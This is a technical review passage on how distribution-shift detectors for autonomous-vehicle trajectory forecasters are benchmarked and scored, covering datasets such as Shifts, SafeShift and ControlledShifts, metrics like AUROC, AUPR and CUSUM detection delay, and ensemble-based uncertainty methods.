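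Shifted scenes, such as a rainy street in a new city, can also be easy to forecast. In the full set of evaluation recordings, 433,576 vehicles are tagged as stationary and 413,920 as moving forward. A car parked in Tel Aviv belongs to a shifted scene, but any forecaster can predict that it will stay parked. If a detector gives that scene a low score, the result counts as an error under the shift label, even though the forecast may be fine.

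For Shifts, Malinin and colleagues deliberately included more scenes in which the forecaster in Yandex's own cars had made mistakes, so the Moscow scenes are probably harder than ordinary Moscow traffic. They also removed scenes in which an onboard system had failed or tracked objects had moved in physically impossible ways. A detector in a real vehicle would need to catch such faults, but Shifts can't be used to test whether it does.

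### Withholding risky scenes

Recording in new cities is expensive, so other researchers split an existing dataset. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) ranked about 170,000 Waymo scenes by how dangerous they were or could easily have become. They kept the top 20 per cent for testing and used the rest for training and validation.

Each road user $i$ gets a score made of two parts:

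$$T_i = I_i + \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}.$$

The individual part $I_i$ combines the highest values of measures such as speed, acceleration and deviation from the speed limit during the track. The pair part $P_{ij}$ does the same for measures that involve another road user $j$, such as the time until the two would collide and how hard one would have to brake to prevent it. A scene's score is a weighted sum of its road users' scores, adjusted for how many there are. Road users close to one that the forecaster has to predict get more weight.

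Recorded traffic contains few near misses, partly because drivers react early. For example, a driver who slows well before a cyclist crosses leaves a track that looks harmless. Stoler and colleagues therefore calculate a second score in which the driver continues along the lane at the same speed, as a distracted driver might, while everyone else moves as recorded. In this version the car hits or nearly hits the cyclist, so the score is high. The final score for each road user is the larger of the two.

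The resulting split hardly changes displacement error. MTR's FDE was 1.59 metres on both the validation scenes and the withheld ones. The collision rate is the average number of other road users whose recorded tracks a forecast path runs into. For MTR, it rose from 0.044 on the validation scenes to 0.100 on the withheld ones. Some of the rise comes from the traffic being closer together, since the rate for the recorded tracks also rose, from 0.005 to 0.017. After subtracting the rate for the recorded tracks, MTR's rate still more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.083.

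Splitting by road type had the opposite effect. When Stoler and colleagues grouped scenes with an existing method based largely on lane shape, MTR's FDE rose slightly on the withheld groups, from 1.50 to 1.55 metres, but its collision rate fell from 0.060 to 0.051. A detector built to identify large displacement errors would thus find little in the *SafeShift* scenes, even though mistakes there are more dangerous.

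The *SafeShift* label also depends partly on what happened after the forecast, because it is based on a score that uses the recorded future. Two scenes with the same past and map can get different labels if a driver later swerves in only one of them, so even a very good detector that uses only the past may mislabel some scenes.

### Withholding combinations of situations

A danger score puts many different scenes into one group. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) instead describes each road user by two contexts. The "ego" context covers the road user's own motion, lane and nearby traffic controls, and the "social" context covers the people and vehicles around it. Both use only the observed past, which is also available to a detector.

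A small network compresses each description to 16 numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the results into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, separately for each type of road user. Suppose one ego context is cars slowing for a stop sign and one social context is cyclists crossing from the right. In the closed-world split, the training data includes both contexts, but never together. In the open-world split, at least one of them is missing from the training data.

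Stoler and colleagues used a Kalman filter's error in predicting position to choose which contexts to withhold. Both test sets were about 20 per cent harder for the filter than the matching validation sets. They averaged errors over classes of difficulty so that the many easy scenes would not dominate. The forecaster was a small version of MTR with 2.5 million parameters.

| Split | ADE, familiar | ADE, withheld | FDE, familiar | FDE, withheld | Mean rise over three measures |
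|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | 2.11 | 2.11 | 4.63 | 4.99 | 5.0% |
| Open-world | 1.97 | 2.12 | 4.33 | 5.15 | 14.7% |

The two test sets are about equally hard for the Kalman filter, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why errors rise three times as much on the open-world set. MTR's performance drops only slightly on the closed-world scenes, which combine familiar situations in new ways, and its ADE doesn't change. A detector that raises no alarm on these scenes may therefore reflect the forecaster's performance reasonably well, even though each missing alarm counts as a miss under the labels.

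The contexts also partly overlap. The silhouette score ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, on a scale where values near one indicate cleanly separated clusters and values near zero indicate overlapping ones. A road user near the edge of a withheld context may therefore closely resemble one in the training data.

### Withholding turns and fast tracks

De Vita and colleagues made simpler splits of Argoverse by removing left turns, right turns or fast tracks from the training data. They trained a separate HiVT forecaster on each reduced set and used the removed tracks as the shifted scenes.

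To find turns, they take the displacement $(\Delta x_i, \Delta y_i)$ at each step of a track and add up the cross products of successive displacements:

$$\phi = \sum_i \left(\Delta x_i\,\Delta y_{i+1} - \Delta y_i\,\Delta x_{i+1}\right).$$

The sum is positive for a left turn, negative for a right turn, and near zero for a straight track. It also depends on speed. For a car that covers $s$ metres per step and turns through a total of $\theta$ radians, the sum is roughly $s^2\theta$. At Argoverse's ten samples per second, a 90-degree left turn gives about 1.0 at eight metres per second and 0.4 at five.

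The cut-offs printed in the paper remove every track with $\phi$ below 1 in one experiment and every track with $\phi$ above −1 in the other. If they were applied as printed, they also removed straight tracks and slow turns, leaving only faster or wider turns in one direction. De Vita and colleagues report that removing so many tracks left the training loss high, and they suspect that training did not converge properly. The detector is then tested on a forecaster that no company would put in a car.

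The speed split uses the median speed in the training data as its cut-off, so at least half of all tracks exceed it at some point, and the "shifted" scenes are ordinary traffic. When the car exceeds the cut-off during the two observed seconds, a program can identify the scene as shifted simply by calculating the car's top speed. A detector's result on this split means little unless it beats that calculation.

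Turns can be much harder to detect. If a car drives straight for the two observed seconds and turns only afterwards, its past may look like that of a car that keeps going straight. The withheld group can therefore include both cars already turning, which a simple rule could find, and cars whose turns could not yet be detected.

### Three shifts from one set of scenes

These splits use different scenes and training sets, so their results are hard to compare. In August 2026, Navarro and colleagues proposed a common method in *ControlledShifts*. A characterization function $c$ turns each scene into a number or a vector, such as a count of road users. A splitting function $f$ then uses this description to assign the scene to the seen part, for training and validation, or to the unseen part, for testing. Researchers can change $c$ to test another kind of shift, or change $f$ to hold out different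 scenes.

They applied this to about 45,000 Waymo scenes, with 70 per cent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. In BackgroundAgents, $c$ is the number of road users that human annotators labelled as irrelevant to the recording car in *Causal Agents*. The test set is the 15 per cent of scenes with the highest counts, with those road users deleted. EgoSafeShift adapts the *SafeShift* score to the viewpoint of the recording car and holds out the top-scoring 15 per cent of scenes for testing.

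For Environments, $c$ turns the map into a graph and describes the graph by how heat would spread through it. A clustering algorithm groups similar maps, and $f$ holds out the most clearly separated groups for testing. These are mostly long, straight roads with few junctions, so the forecaster trains on complicated roads and is tested on simple ones.

Navarro and colleagues trained four established forecasters and a small reference model that receives only the recording car's own track. The table gives the change in error from the validation scenes to the test scenes.

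| Split | minFDE, reference | minFDE, four forecasters | Collision rate, reference | Collision rate, four forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +1% | −1 to +1% | −4% | −7 to +4% |
| BackgroundAgents | +12% | +21 to +27% | −12% | −39 to +12% |
| EgoSafeShift | +3% | +8 to +21% | +8% | +21 to +45% |
| Environments | −5% | +8 to +37% | −7% | −9 to 0% |

The reference model helps separate the effect of shift from the difficulty of the scenes. In Environments, its error falls because straight roads are easier, yet the errors of all four forecasters rise. This is good evidence that they learned something from the complicated roads that does not hold on straight ones. In EgoSafeShift, the reference error rises by only 3 per cent, so the withheld scenes are not much harder to forecast from the track alone. The collision rate changes most there, as in the original *SafeShift*.

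The BackgroundAgents results are harder to interpret. Averaged over all five models, minFDE rises by 21 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent for the uniform split. But it also rises by 12 per cent for the reference model, which ignores other road users and so can't be affected by their deletion. Crowded scenes are apparently harder to forecast even for this model, so perhaps half of the rise for the other four comes from the choice of scenes and not from the deletion.

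The average collision rate in BackgroundAgents falls by 22 per cent even though the forecasts get worse. Navarro and colleagues attribute this to the forecasts rarely colliding with the relevant road users who remain after the deletion. Part of the fall is probably due to the deletion itself, which leaves fewer people and vehicles to hit. The reference model's collision rate also falls, by 12 per cent, even though its forecasts cannot respond to the deletion, which supports this explanation.

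The explanation is incomplete, though, because the collision rate falls by 34 to 39 per cent for three of the forecasters but rises by 12 per cent for AutoBot. A cleaner test would use the same crowded scenes with and without the deletion, and count collisions with the same relevant road users both times. Without such a test, the lower collision rate is not evidence that the forecasts became safer.

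Collision rates also vary without any shift. AutoBot's rate fell by 7 per cent on the uniform split. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so the small falls in Environments may be due to chance.

To summarise performance across splits, they compare each forecaster with a reference. For each of five error measures, they divide the reference's error by the forecaster's, so a ratio above one means that the forecaster did better. The score for a split is

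$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\sqrt{\rho_m^{\text{seen}}\,\rho_m^{\text{unseen}}},$$

where $\rho_m$ is the ratio for measure $m$. For the quality score, the reference is the model that receives only the track. For the stability score, it is the same forecaster trained and tested on the uniform split. Averaging over the three shifted splits gives these results:

| Forecaster | Parameters | Quality | Stability |
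|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 27.2 million | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Track-only reference | 0.6 million | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The least accurate model is the most stable, partly because its accuracy can't fall much further. The stability score is also higher when the data is easy. The reference scores 1.19 in Environments because its errors on both the validation and test scenes are lower there than on the uniform split.

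Combining the two ratios with a square root can also obscure a loss in accuracy. On the Environments split, MTR's minFDE rises from 3.24 metres on validation scenes to 3.49 on test scenes, while on the uniform split both values are about 3.32. Dividing the uniform-split error by the Environments error gives 1.02 for validation and 0.95 for test. The square root of their product is 0.99, which barely reflects the rise of nearly 8 per cent between validation and test. The two errors are more useful separately for judging whether a forecaster needs a shift detector.

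### Altering recorded tracks

Altering a track changes only one thing, rather than the many that change when scenes are withheld. Researchers can therefore compare forecasts for the same road and traffic with and without the change. They also know exactly when the shift begins, which is necessary for measuring how long a detector takes to raise an alarm.

In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) adapted the attack by Zhang and colleagues to alter scenes by moving a single point in one vehicle's observed track. They call these scenes "deceptive" because a person would struggle to notice the difference. They chose this alteration because, they say, debris on the road or a small change in driving can cause a similar deviation.

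The reported average rise in ADE is 148.8 per cent, but the errors listed for two forecasters on three datasets give a mean rise of about 93 per cent. The rises range from 35 per cent on nuScenes to 165 per cent on ApolloScape. The reported average is close to the result for ApolloScape alone.

Guo and Su (2026) did find a rise of about that size across all their datasets in a later experiment, reported in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. They moved the observed points by 0.50 metres on average, within the same limits on distance, speed and acceleration that Zhang and colleagues used. Mean ADE rose from 1.17 to 2.89 metres, and the increase was between 142 and 153 per cent for every combination of forecaster and dataset.

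The rise of 1.72 metres is more than three times the average change to the track because, as in the original attack, the forecaster extrapolates small errors in the vehicle's apparent speed and direction.

Guo and Su present the altered tracks as models of real hazards such as sensor failures, snow-covered roads and vehicles cutting in. The comparison is weak because snow affects many vehicles at once and for a long time, and neither its effects nor ordinary tracking noise is chosen to maximise error.

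Choosing an alteration because it raises forecast error also favours detectors that monitor that error. A detector that compares road layouts will find nothing, because the road is the same, though it might do well in Tel Aviv. Results on altered tracks therefore can't show that monitoring errors is better in general. A fairer test would also include natural shifts that begin at a known time, such as when a car leaves a motorway for a dense city centre.

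In all these datasets, the recorded road users do the same thing whatever the self-driving car does. Tests for planners remove that limit by letting the vehicle act in simulation, as the CARNOVEL benchmark did in 2020. In a benchmark from July 2026, planners trained on data from North America and Singapore drive through 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. A separate test adds random disturbances to the vehicle's own motion. Planners trained to imitate human drivers often failed among dense crowds of pedestrians and kept drifting off course when successive disturbances pushed in similar directions. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of its own actions, lost less performance in both tests.

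## How a shift detector is scored

A detector gives each scene a shift score, and a dataset such as Shifts labels the scene as in-distribution or shifted. The most common measures test whether shifted scenes get higher scores. Others test whether high scores go with large forecast errors, without using the label. A detector that runs continuously is judged by how soon it raises an alarm after the traffic changes and how often it raises a false alarm.

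### Ranking scenes by score

Suppose a detector scores ten scenes, four of which are shifted. If the threshold is one of the ten scores, the detector flags every scene with that score or higher.

| Score | Scene | Shifted scenes flagged | In-distribution scenes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Shifted | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 8 | In-distribution | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Shifted | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.67 |
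| 6 | Shifted | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 |
| 5 | In-distribution | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | In-distribution | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Shifted | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.57 |
| 2 | In-distribution | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | In-distribution | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.44 |
| 0 | In-distribution | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.40 |

A detector's detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of shifted scenes that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution scenes that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged scenes that are shifted.

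AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to work out by hand: the chance that a random shifted scene scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. The ten scenes form 24 such pairs. The shifted scene with score 9 is higher in all six of its pairs, those with scores 7 and 6 are higher in five each, and the one with score 3 is higher in three. The AUROC is 19/24, or 79 per cent. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that anyone has found a usable threshold.

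The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, replaces the false-positive rate with precision. A common way to compute it is average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j,$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall at the $j$-th highest score, and $R_0 = 0$. Here recall rises by a quarter at each shifted scene, so the result is the mean of 1.00, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.57, or 75 per cent. Guessing would give about 40 per cent, the share of shifted scenes in the set. Researchers can also compute the area with the in-distribution scenes as the class to find, which gives 88 per cent for the same ten scores. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, reports both versions.

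FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95 per cent of shifted scenes. The example has only four shifted scenes, so the detector has to catch all four, which puts the threshold at 3 and FPR@95 at 50 per cent. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, uses this definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of in-distribution scenes are accepted as in-distribution, and reports the share of shifted scenes that are accepted too. In the example, all six in-distribution scenes must be accepted, and so are three of the four shifted scenes, which makes "FPR95" 75 per cent. Guo and Su describe their FPR@95 as a high-recall operating point, which suggests they use the first definition.

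### When shifted scenes are rare

Let $\pi$ be the share of scenes that are shifted, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If a detector catches 95 per cent of shifted scenes and flags 30 per cent of in-distribution ones, about 54 per cent of its alarms are correct on the Shifts evaluation set, where 27 per cent of scenes are shifted. If only 1 per cent of scenes were shifted, about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Out of 10,000 scenes, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 2,970. For half of its alarms to be correct at that shift rate, it would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred in-distribution scenes.

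Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on $\pi$. If every in-distribution scene in the table appeared ten times, AUROC would still be 79 per cent and FPR@95 50 per cent, but average precision would fall from 75 to 38 per cent. With in-distribution scenes as the class to find, average precision would instead rise from 88 to 98 per cent. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when shifted cases are rare, and describes AUPR as more suitable in that situation.

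But AUPR reflects a detector's performance on the road only if the test set has the same share of shifted scenes as the road. The simulated collision test by De Vita and colleagues has 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that end in a crash, so 76 per cent of the alarms from the detector above would be correct there. The share on the road also changes. It may be close to zero on the routes where a company recorded its training data and close to one on the day it starts driving in a new city. A developer can calculate the precision for each case from $d$ and $f$ at the chosen threshold, but not from AUPR alone.

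### Replacing the most uncertain forecasts

Malinin and colleagues use an error-retention curve, which doesn't require the shift label. They sort the forecasts by uncertainty, replace the most uncertain one with the true path, and recompute the mean error over the whole dataset. They repeat this with the next most uncertain forecast until all have been replaced. This simulates a vehicle that can hand the cases it is least certain about to a person who is always right.

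Suppose four forecasts have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres, and the uncertainty puts them in exactly that order.

| Forecasts kept | Mean error, others replaced by the truth | Mean error, others dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined |

The area under the curve, called R-AUC, summarises the result, and lower is better. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.69 for the perfect order and 1.31 for the reverse order. A random order gives 1.0 on average, because the average curve falls in a straight line from the initial mean error of 2 to 0.

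Wiederer and colleagues describe a different procedure, but their numbers fit replacement. They write that they discard the most uncertain scenes and average the error over the rest, as in the last column. Under that procedure, discarding scenes in random order would leave the average unchanged, so the area would equal the mean error. They report an area of 0.536 for random order, exactly half the mean error of 1.072. A reader can therefore probably compare their numbers with those of Malinin and colleagues.

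The choice affects how heavily a confident mistake counts. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), a study of classifiers that may decline to answer, distinguishes selective risk, which divides the total error by the number of accepted cases, from generalised risk, which divides it by the number of all cases, as the Shifts curve does. If the forecast with the four-metre error in the example were the last one left, dropping the others would raise the average from 2 to 4, while replacing them would lower it to 1. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk at a single fixed threshold, where it is the average error of the forecasts that the planner will use. They object to averaging it over all thresholds, because the few most confident cases then dominate the area under the curve.

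R-AUC also improves when the forecasts become more accurate. Halving every error halves the area, even if the uncertainty estimates rank the scenes no better. Malinin and colleagues want a measure that reflects both accuracy and ranking quality, but they concede that accuracy can outweigh ranking quality when most errors are of similar size. Comparing a forecaster's R-AUC with the values it would get from random and perfect orderings helps separate the two.

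They also propose a second curve, for which a forecast counts as acceptable if its error is below a fixed limit. This curve plots F1 against the number of forecasts kept. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of kept forecasts that are acceptable and the share of acceptable forecasts that are kept. With a limit of 1.5 metres, two of the four example forecasts are acceptable, and F1 is 0.67 with all four kept, 0.8 with three, 1 with two and 0.67 with one.

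Traub and colleagues point out that the area under this F1 curve can fall as the model gets better. Even with a perfect ranking, the area peaks at about 0.71 when 56 per cent of forecasts are acceptable and drops to 0.61 when all of them are. It drops because keeping only a few forecasts then means rejecting many good ones, which lowers F1. Malinin and colleagues also report F1 with 95 per cent of forecasts kept, since they don't want a system to reject more than 5 per cent of its input.

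### Judging uncertainty with or without accuracy

Researchers usually measure robustness by how much accuracy falls on shifted data, and separately judge uncertainty estimates by how well they identify that data. Malinin and colleagues think the two should be assessed together, since shifted scenes can be easy to forecast. They want a model to be accurate where possible and to report high uncertainty elsewhere, so that the car can take extra care or ask a remote operator for help.

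In their weather-forecasting data, the measure that was better at detecting shift was slightly worse at identifying acceptable forecasts. Disagreement within an ensemble of ten models detected shifted data with an AUROC of 79.9 per cent, against 66.0 per cent for total predicted variance. For identifying acceptable forecasts, total variance had an F1 area of 52.4 per cent, against 50.4 per cent for disagreement.

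Wiederer and colleagues still want a separate novelty score. They argue that a scene with low uncertainty and high novelty needs careful treatment, because the training data contained nothing like it. The module that estimates uncertainty learned from the same data as the forecaster, so it may be just as wrong in a new kind of scene. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argue more generally that test error no longer predicts performance once the inputs come from another distribution, so a system should first check whether they do.

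The better test depends on how the detector will be used. A retention curve is more direct for deciding when a car should slow down, since a novelty alarm about a parked car in a new city doesn't help with that decision. A company deciding whether its existing safety tests cover a new town needs to detect novelty even if the first forecasts there happen to be good.

### Detection delay and false alarms

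A detector that watches traffic over time receives a sequence of forecast errors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and stops at some step $\tau$ to raise an alarm. Let $\nu$ be the unknown step at which the distribution of errors changes. The mean time to false alarm, MTFA, is the average number of steps to the first alarm when no change ever comes:

$$\text{MTFA} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau].$$

Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. The worst-case average detection delay, WADD, is

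$$\text{WADD} = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[(\tau - \nu + 1)^+ \mid e_1, \dots, e_{\nu-1}\right].$$

The expectation averages the delay over what happens after the change, and $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to zero. The other two operators maximise this average over the history before the change and the time of the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this measure pessimistic and describes an alternative that averages over the history instead.

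A detector can achieve the shortest possible delay by raising an alarm at every step, or an infinite mean time to false alarm (MTFA) by never raising one, so neither measure is enough on its own. A detector that ignores the errors and raises an alarm at random, with probability 0.01 at each step, has an MTFA and an average delay of 100 steps each. Random alarms are therefore the chance baseline, like an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a useful detector needs a delay far below its MTFA.

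For this reason, Guo and colleagues adjust every method's threshold to give the same MTFA before they compare delays. Guo and Su do the same, but they list delays of 17 to 81 time steps at an MTFA of about 2. The delays and the MTFA can't be in the same unit, because a detector that raised alarms at random, on average every second step, would have the same MTFA and a shorter delay. The MTFA may be a logarithm or a count of blocks of errors, and readers can't convert it into minutes of driving without knowing the unit.

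The measured delay also depends on the detector's state when the change occurs. Guo and colleagues estimated the worst-case delay from 10,000 trials in which the change came at step zero. This is a hard case for CUSUM, which adds up evidence of a change, because it starts with none. But the test may exaggerate the delay of one of their baselines, which compares each error with a moving average of recent errors and has no earlier errors to use at step zero.

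The alarm can also come later than the formula suggests, because a vehicle can't compute the full error of a three-second forecast until three seconds after making it. The published delay counts steps in the sequence of errors. If each error is indexed by the time of its forecast, the alarm comes up to three seconds later than the published delay.

### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold for a detector that scores single scenes at, say, the 95th percentile of its scores on in-distribution scenes held back from training. This requires no shifted scenes, but it produces many false alarms. At ten scores per second, flagging 5 per cent of ordinary scenes means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Reducing that to one per hour requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 36,000. The Shifts evaluation set has 26,865 in-distribution scenes, too few to measure such a rate.

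The FPR@95 threshold depends on the scores of shifted scenes, which a developer may not have. *OOD-RL-Bench* found that a detector can separate normal and anomalous scores well at matched times, even when its score is slow to cross the threshold set for deployment.

For CUSUM, theory links the threshold $b$ to both measures. As Guo and colleagues explain, setting $b = |\ln \alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ per step, and for small $\alpha$ the worst-case delay is about

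$$\text{WADD} \approx \frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the errors after the change from those before it, which measures how much evidence of the change one error provides on average. In one of their examples $b$ is 7, which guarantees an MTFA of about 1,100 steps, or less than two minutes at ten steps per second. An MTFA of ten hours would need $b \approx 12.8$. If $D$ is 0.5, this increase in $b$ raises the delay from about 14 steps to 26, so the false-alarm rate falls by a factor of over 300 while the delay less than doubles. The guarantee assumes independent errors with known distributions, but real driving errors come in calm and noisy spells.

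### Choosing settings on shifted scenes

Most detectors have settings besides the threshold, and researchers with labelled shifted scenes can pick whichever settings score best. Shafaei and colleagues tested how misleading this can be in image classification. They trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish two datasets, and it was almost always right on new images from both. When they tested it with a third dataset in place of the second, its average accuracy fell to 68 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They therefore recommend tuning on one set of outliers and testing on another. Across 308 combinations of three datasets, the most adaptable methods tended to lose the most accuracy.

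Wiederer and colleagues tuned far less. Their novelty score depends on the number of components in a mixture model. They tried eight options and chose six components, which gave the highest AUROC on the labelled development set. The final test used different cities, so it partly follows the advice of Shafaei and colleagues. But the same company recorded both sets with its own fleet, and a developer with no labelled shifted scenes could not have made this choice. Malinin and colleagues intended the shift labels for analysis, not for building models.

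Choosing whether high or low scores indicate shift also uses the labels. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 29 per cent into 71, so anyone who can reverse it after seeing the labels never has to report less than 50. De Vita and colleagues expected shifted scenes to have larger gradients, but on Argoverse the gradients were often smaller. The AUROCs above 70 per cent reported there are hard to explain unless the score was reversed. In their collision test, they set the direction of the baseline scores so that higher values indicated crashes. This removed earlier results below 50 per cent and, if anything, helped the baselines.

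Before a detector is used in a vehicle, its designers must fix whether a high or a low score signals shift. Suppose shifted scenes score higher than familiar ones in one city and lower in another. A researcher who reverses the score for the second city can report 71 per cent in both. On the road, without that reversal, the same detector would get 71 per cent in the first city and 29 per cent in the second, where it would raise most of its alarms in familiar scenes.

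## Detectors that read the forecast: ensembles and predicted uncertainty

A forecaster already attaches a weight and a spread to each path, so the shift score that takes the least extra computation is a measure of the forecast's predicted uncertainty. This could be the entropy of the weights or the variance of the whole mixture. But predicted uncertainty can be higher at a familiar junction than on an unfamiliar road.

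A detector that uses predicted variance as its score can rank a familiar scene above an unfamiliar one. At a familiar T-junction, a forecaster might give equal weight to two paths that put a car ten metres to the left or ten metres to the right in three seconds, each with a standard deviation of one metre. The variance of this mixture is $1 + 10^2 = 101$ square metres. On a bend unlike any in its training data, the same forecaster may return one path straight ahead with a standard deviation of one metre, which gives a variance of 1 square metre. Any threshold low enough to flag the bend would also flag the junction.

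### Ensembles and dropout

Training several forecasters can separate the two cases. In a deep ensemble, the developer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights. The networks learn to make similar forecasts in scenes like those in the training data, but their forecasts can differ elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) also trains each network on its own random sample of the training data, in which the same example may appear more than once.

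Monte Carlo dropout produces several different forecasts from only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step and is normally disabled after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the network several times. Malinin and colleagues explain that separately trained networks tend to reach different solutions, whereas dropout produces variations around a single one.

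Suppose that network $i$ out of $M$ forecasts a position with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $\mu_*$ be the average of the means. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), which forecasts pedestrians, splits the total variance into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{average variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mu_i^2 - \mu_*^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

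The average variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the means, epistemic uncertainty. The following example has two scenes with two networks each, with means in metres and variances in square metres.

| Scene | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average variance | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts are vague | mean 0, variance 17 | mean 0, variance 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
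| Confident forecasts conflict | mean 4, variance 1 | mean −4, variance 1 | 1 | 16 | 17 |

The total is the same, so only the disagreement distinguishes the scenes. Researchers still use both dropout and ensembles to produce several forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies both to highway traffic, passes each output through a model of vehicle motion and measures how much the resulting positions vary.

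Variance works less well when each network returns several paths, as *Stochasticity in Motion* points out. Suppose both networks forecast the two exits of the T-junction, but one gives the left exit a weight of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. Their mean positions lie two metres on either side of the centre, so the disagreement is 4 square metres even though the forecasts are nearly the same. If instead one network forecasts the two exits with equal weights and the other forecasts a single path straight ahead, both means lie at the centre and the disagreement is zero, although the forecasts have nothing in common.

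The mutual information that *Stochasticity in Motion* uses for epistemic uncertainty handles both cases. It is about 0.02 for the small difference in weights and 0.69 for the conflicting forecasts ($\ln 2$, the maximum for two networks). To estimate it, the paper fits a Gaussian mixture to the final positions from each network, draws the same number of samples from each mixture, and compares the entropy of the combined forecast with the average entropy of the separate ones. To avoid running several full networks, it suggests training one network to reproduce the whole ensemble or varying only the last layer.

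Neither measure can detect an error that all the networks share. If five networks have learned to extend the past track and make little use of the map, all five will predict a path straight off the road at an unfamiliar bend, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble both to detect shift and to choose a safer path. Their method, robust imitative planning, plans for the self-driving vehicle itself and does not forecast other road users. Each of $K$ networks learns from recorded expert driving to assign a density $q_k(y \mid x)$ to any plan $y$. The shift score is the variance of the log density across the networks:

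$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\bigl[\ln q_k(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

The planner also uses the ensemble to choose a plan, because a high score doesn't determine where the vehicle should go. The worst-case version picks the plan whose lowest log density across the networks is highest, and the averaging version picks the plan with the highest mean log density. Both also favour plans that end near the goal. The table shows how this could work with two networks and an obstacle unlike any in the training data.

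| Plan | Log density, network 1 | Log density, network 2 | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −13 | −7 | −13 | 36 |
| Swerve right | −13 | −1 | −7 | −13 | 36 |
| Slow down | −3 | −4 | −3.5 | −4 | 0.25 |

Network 1 alone would swerve left and network 2 alone would swerve right, but both rules select slowing down, a plan with a variance of only 0.25. Because Filos and colleagues compute the score for the chosen plan, it can stay low in a very strange scene as long as the networks agree on that plan. This is reasonable for a planner but makes the score less suitable for measuring novelty.

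They tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks they built in the CARLA simulator. The planners learned from a rule-based autopilot in one town, then drove in situations absent from the training data, with 70 runs on abnormal turns, 40 on hills and 50 on roundabouts. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
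|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest density from any network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, averaging | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The planner in the second row is a control because it has the same number of networks but follows whichever is most confident. Its poor result on roundabouts suggests that the gain comes from how the planner combines the networks. Even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout runs. On abnormal turns, the standard errors are 9 to 14 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

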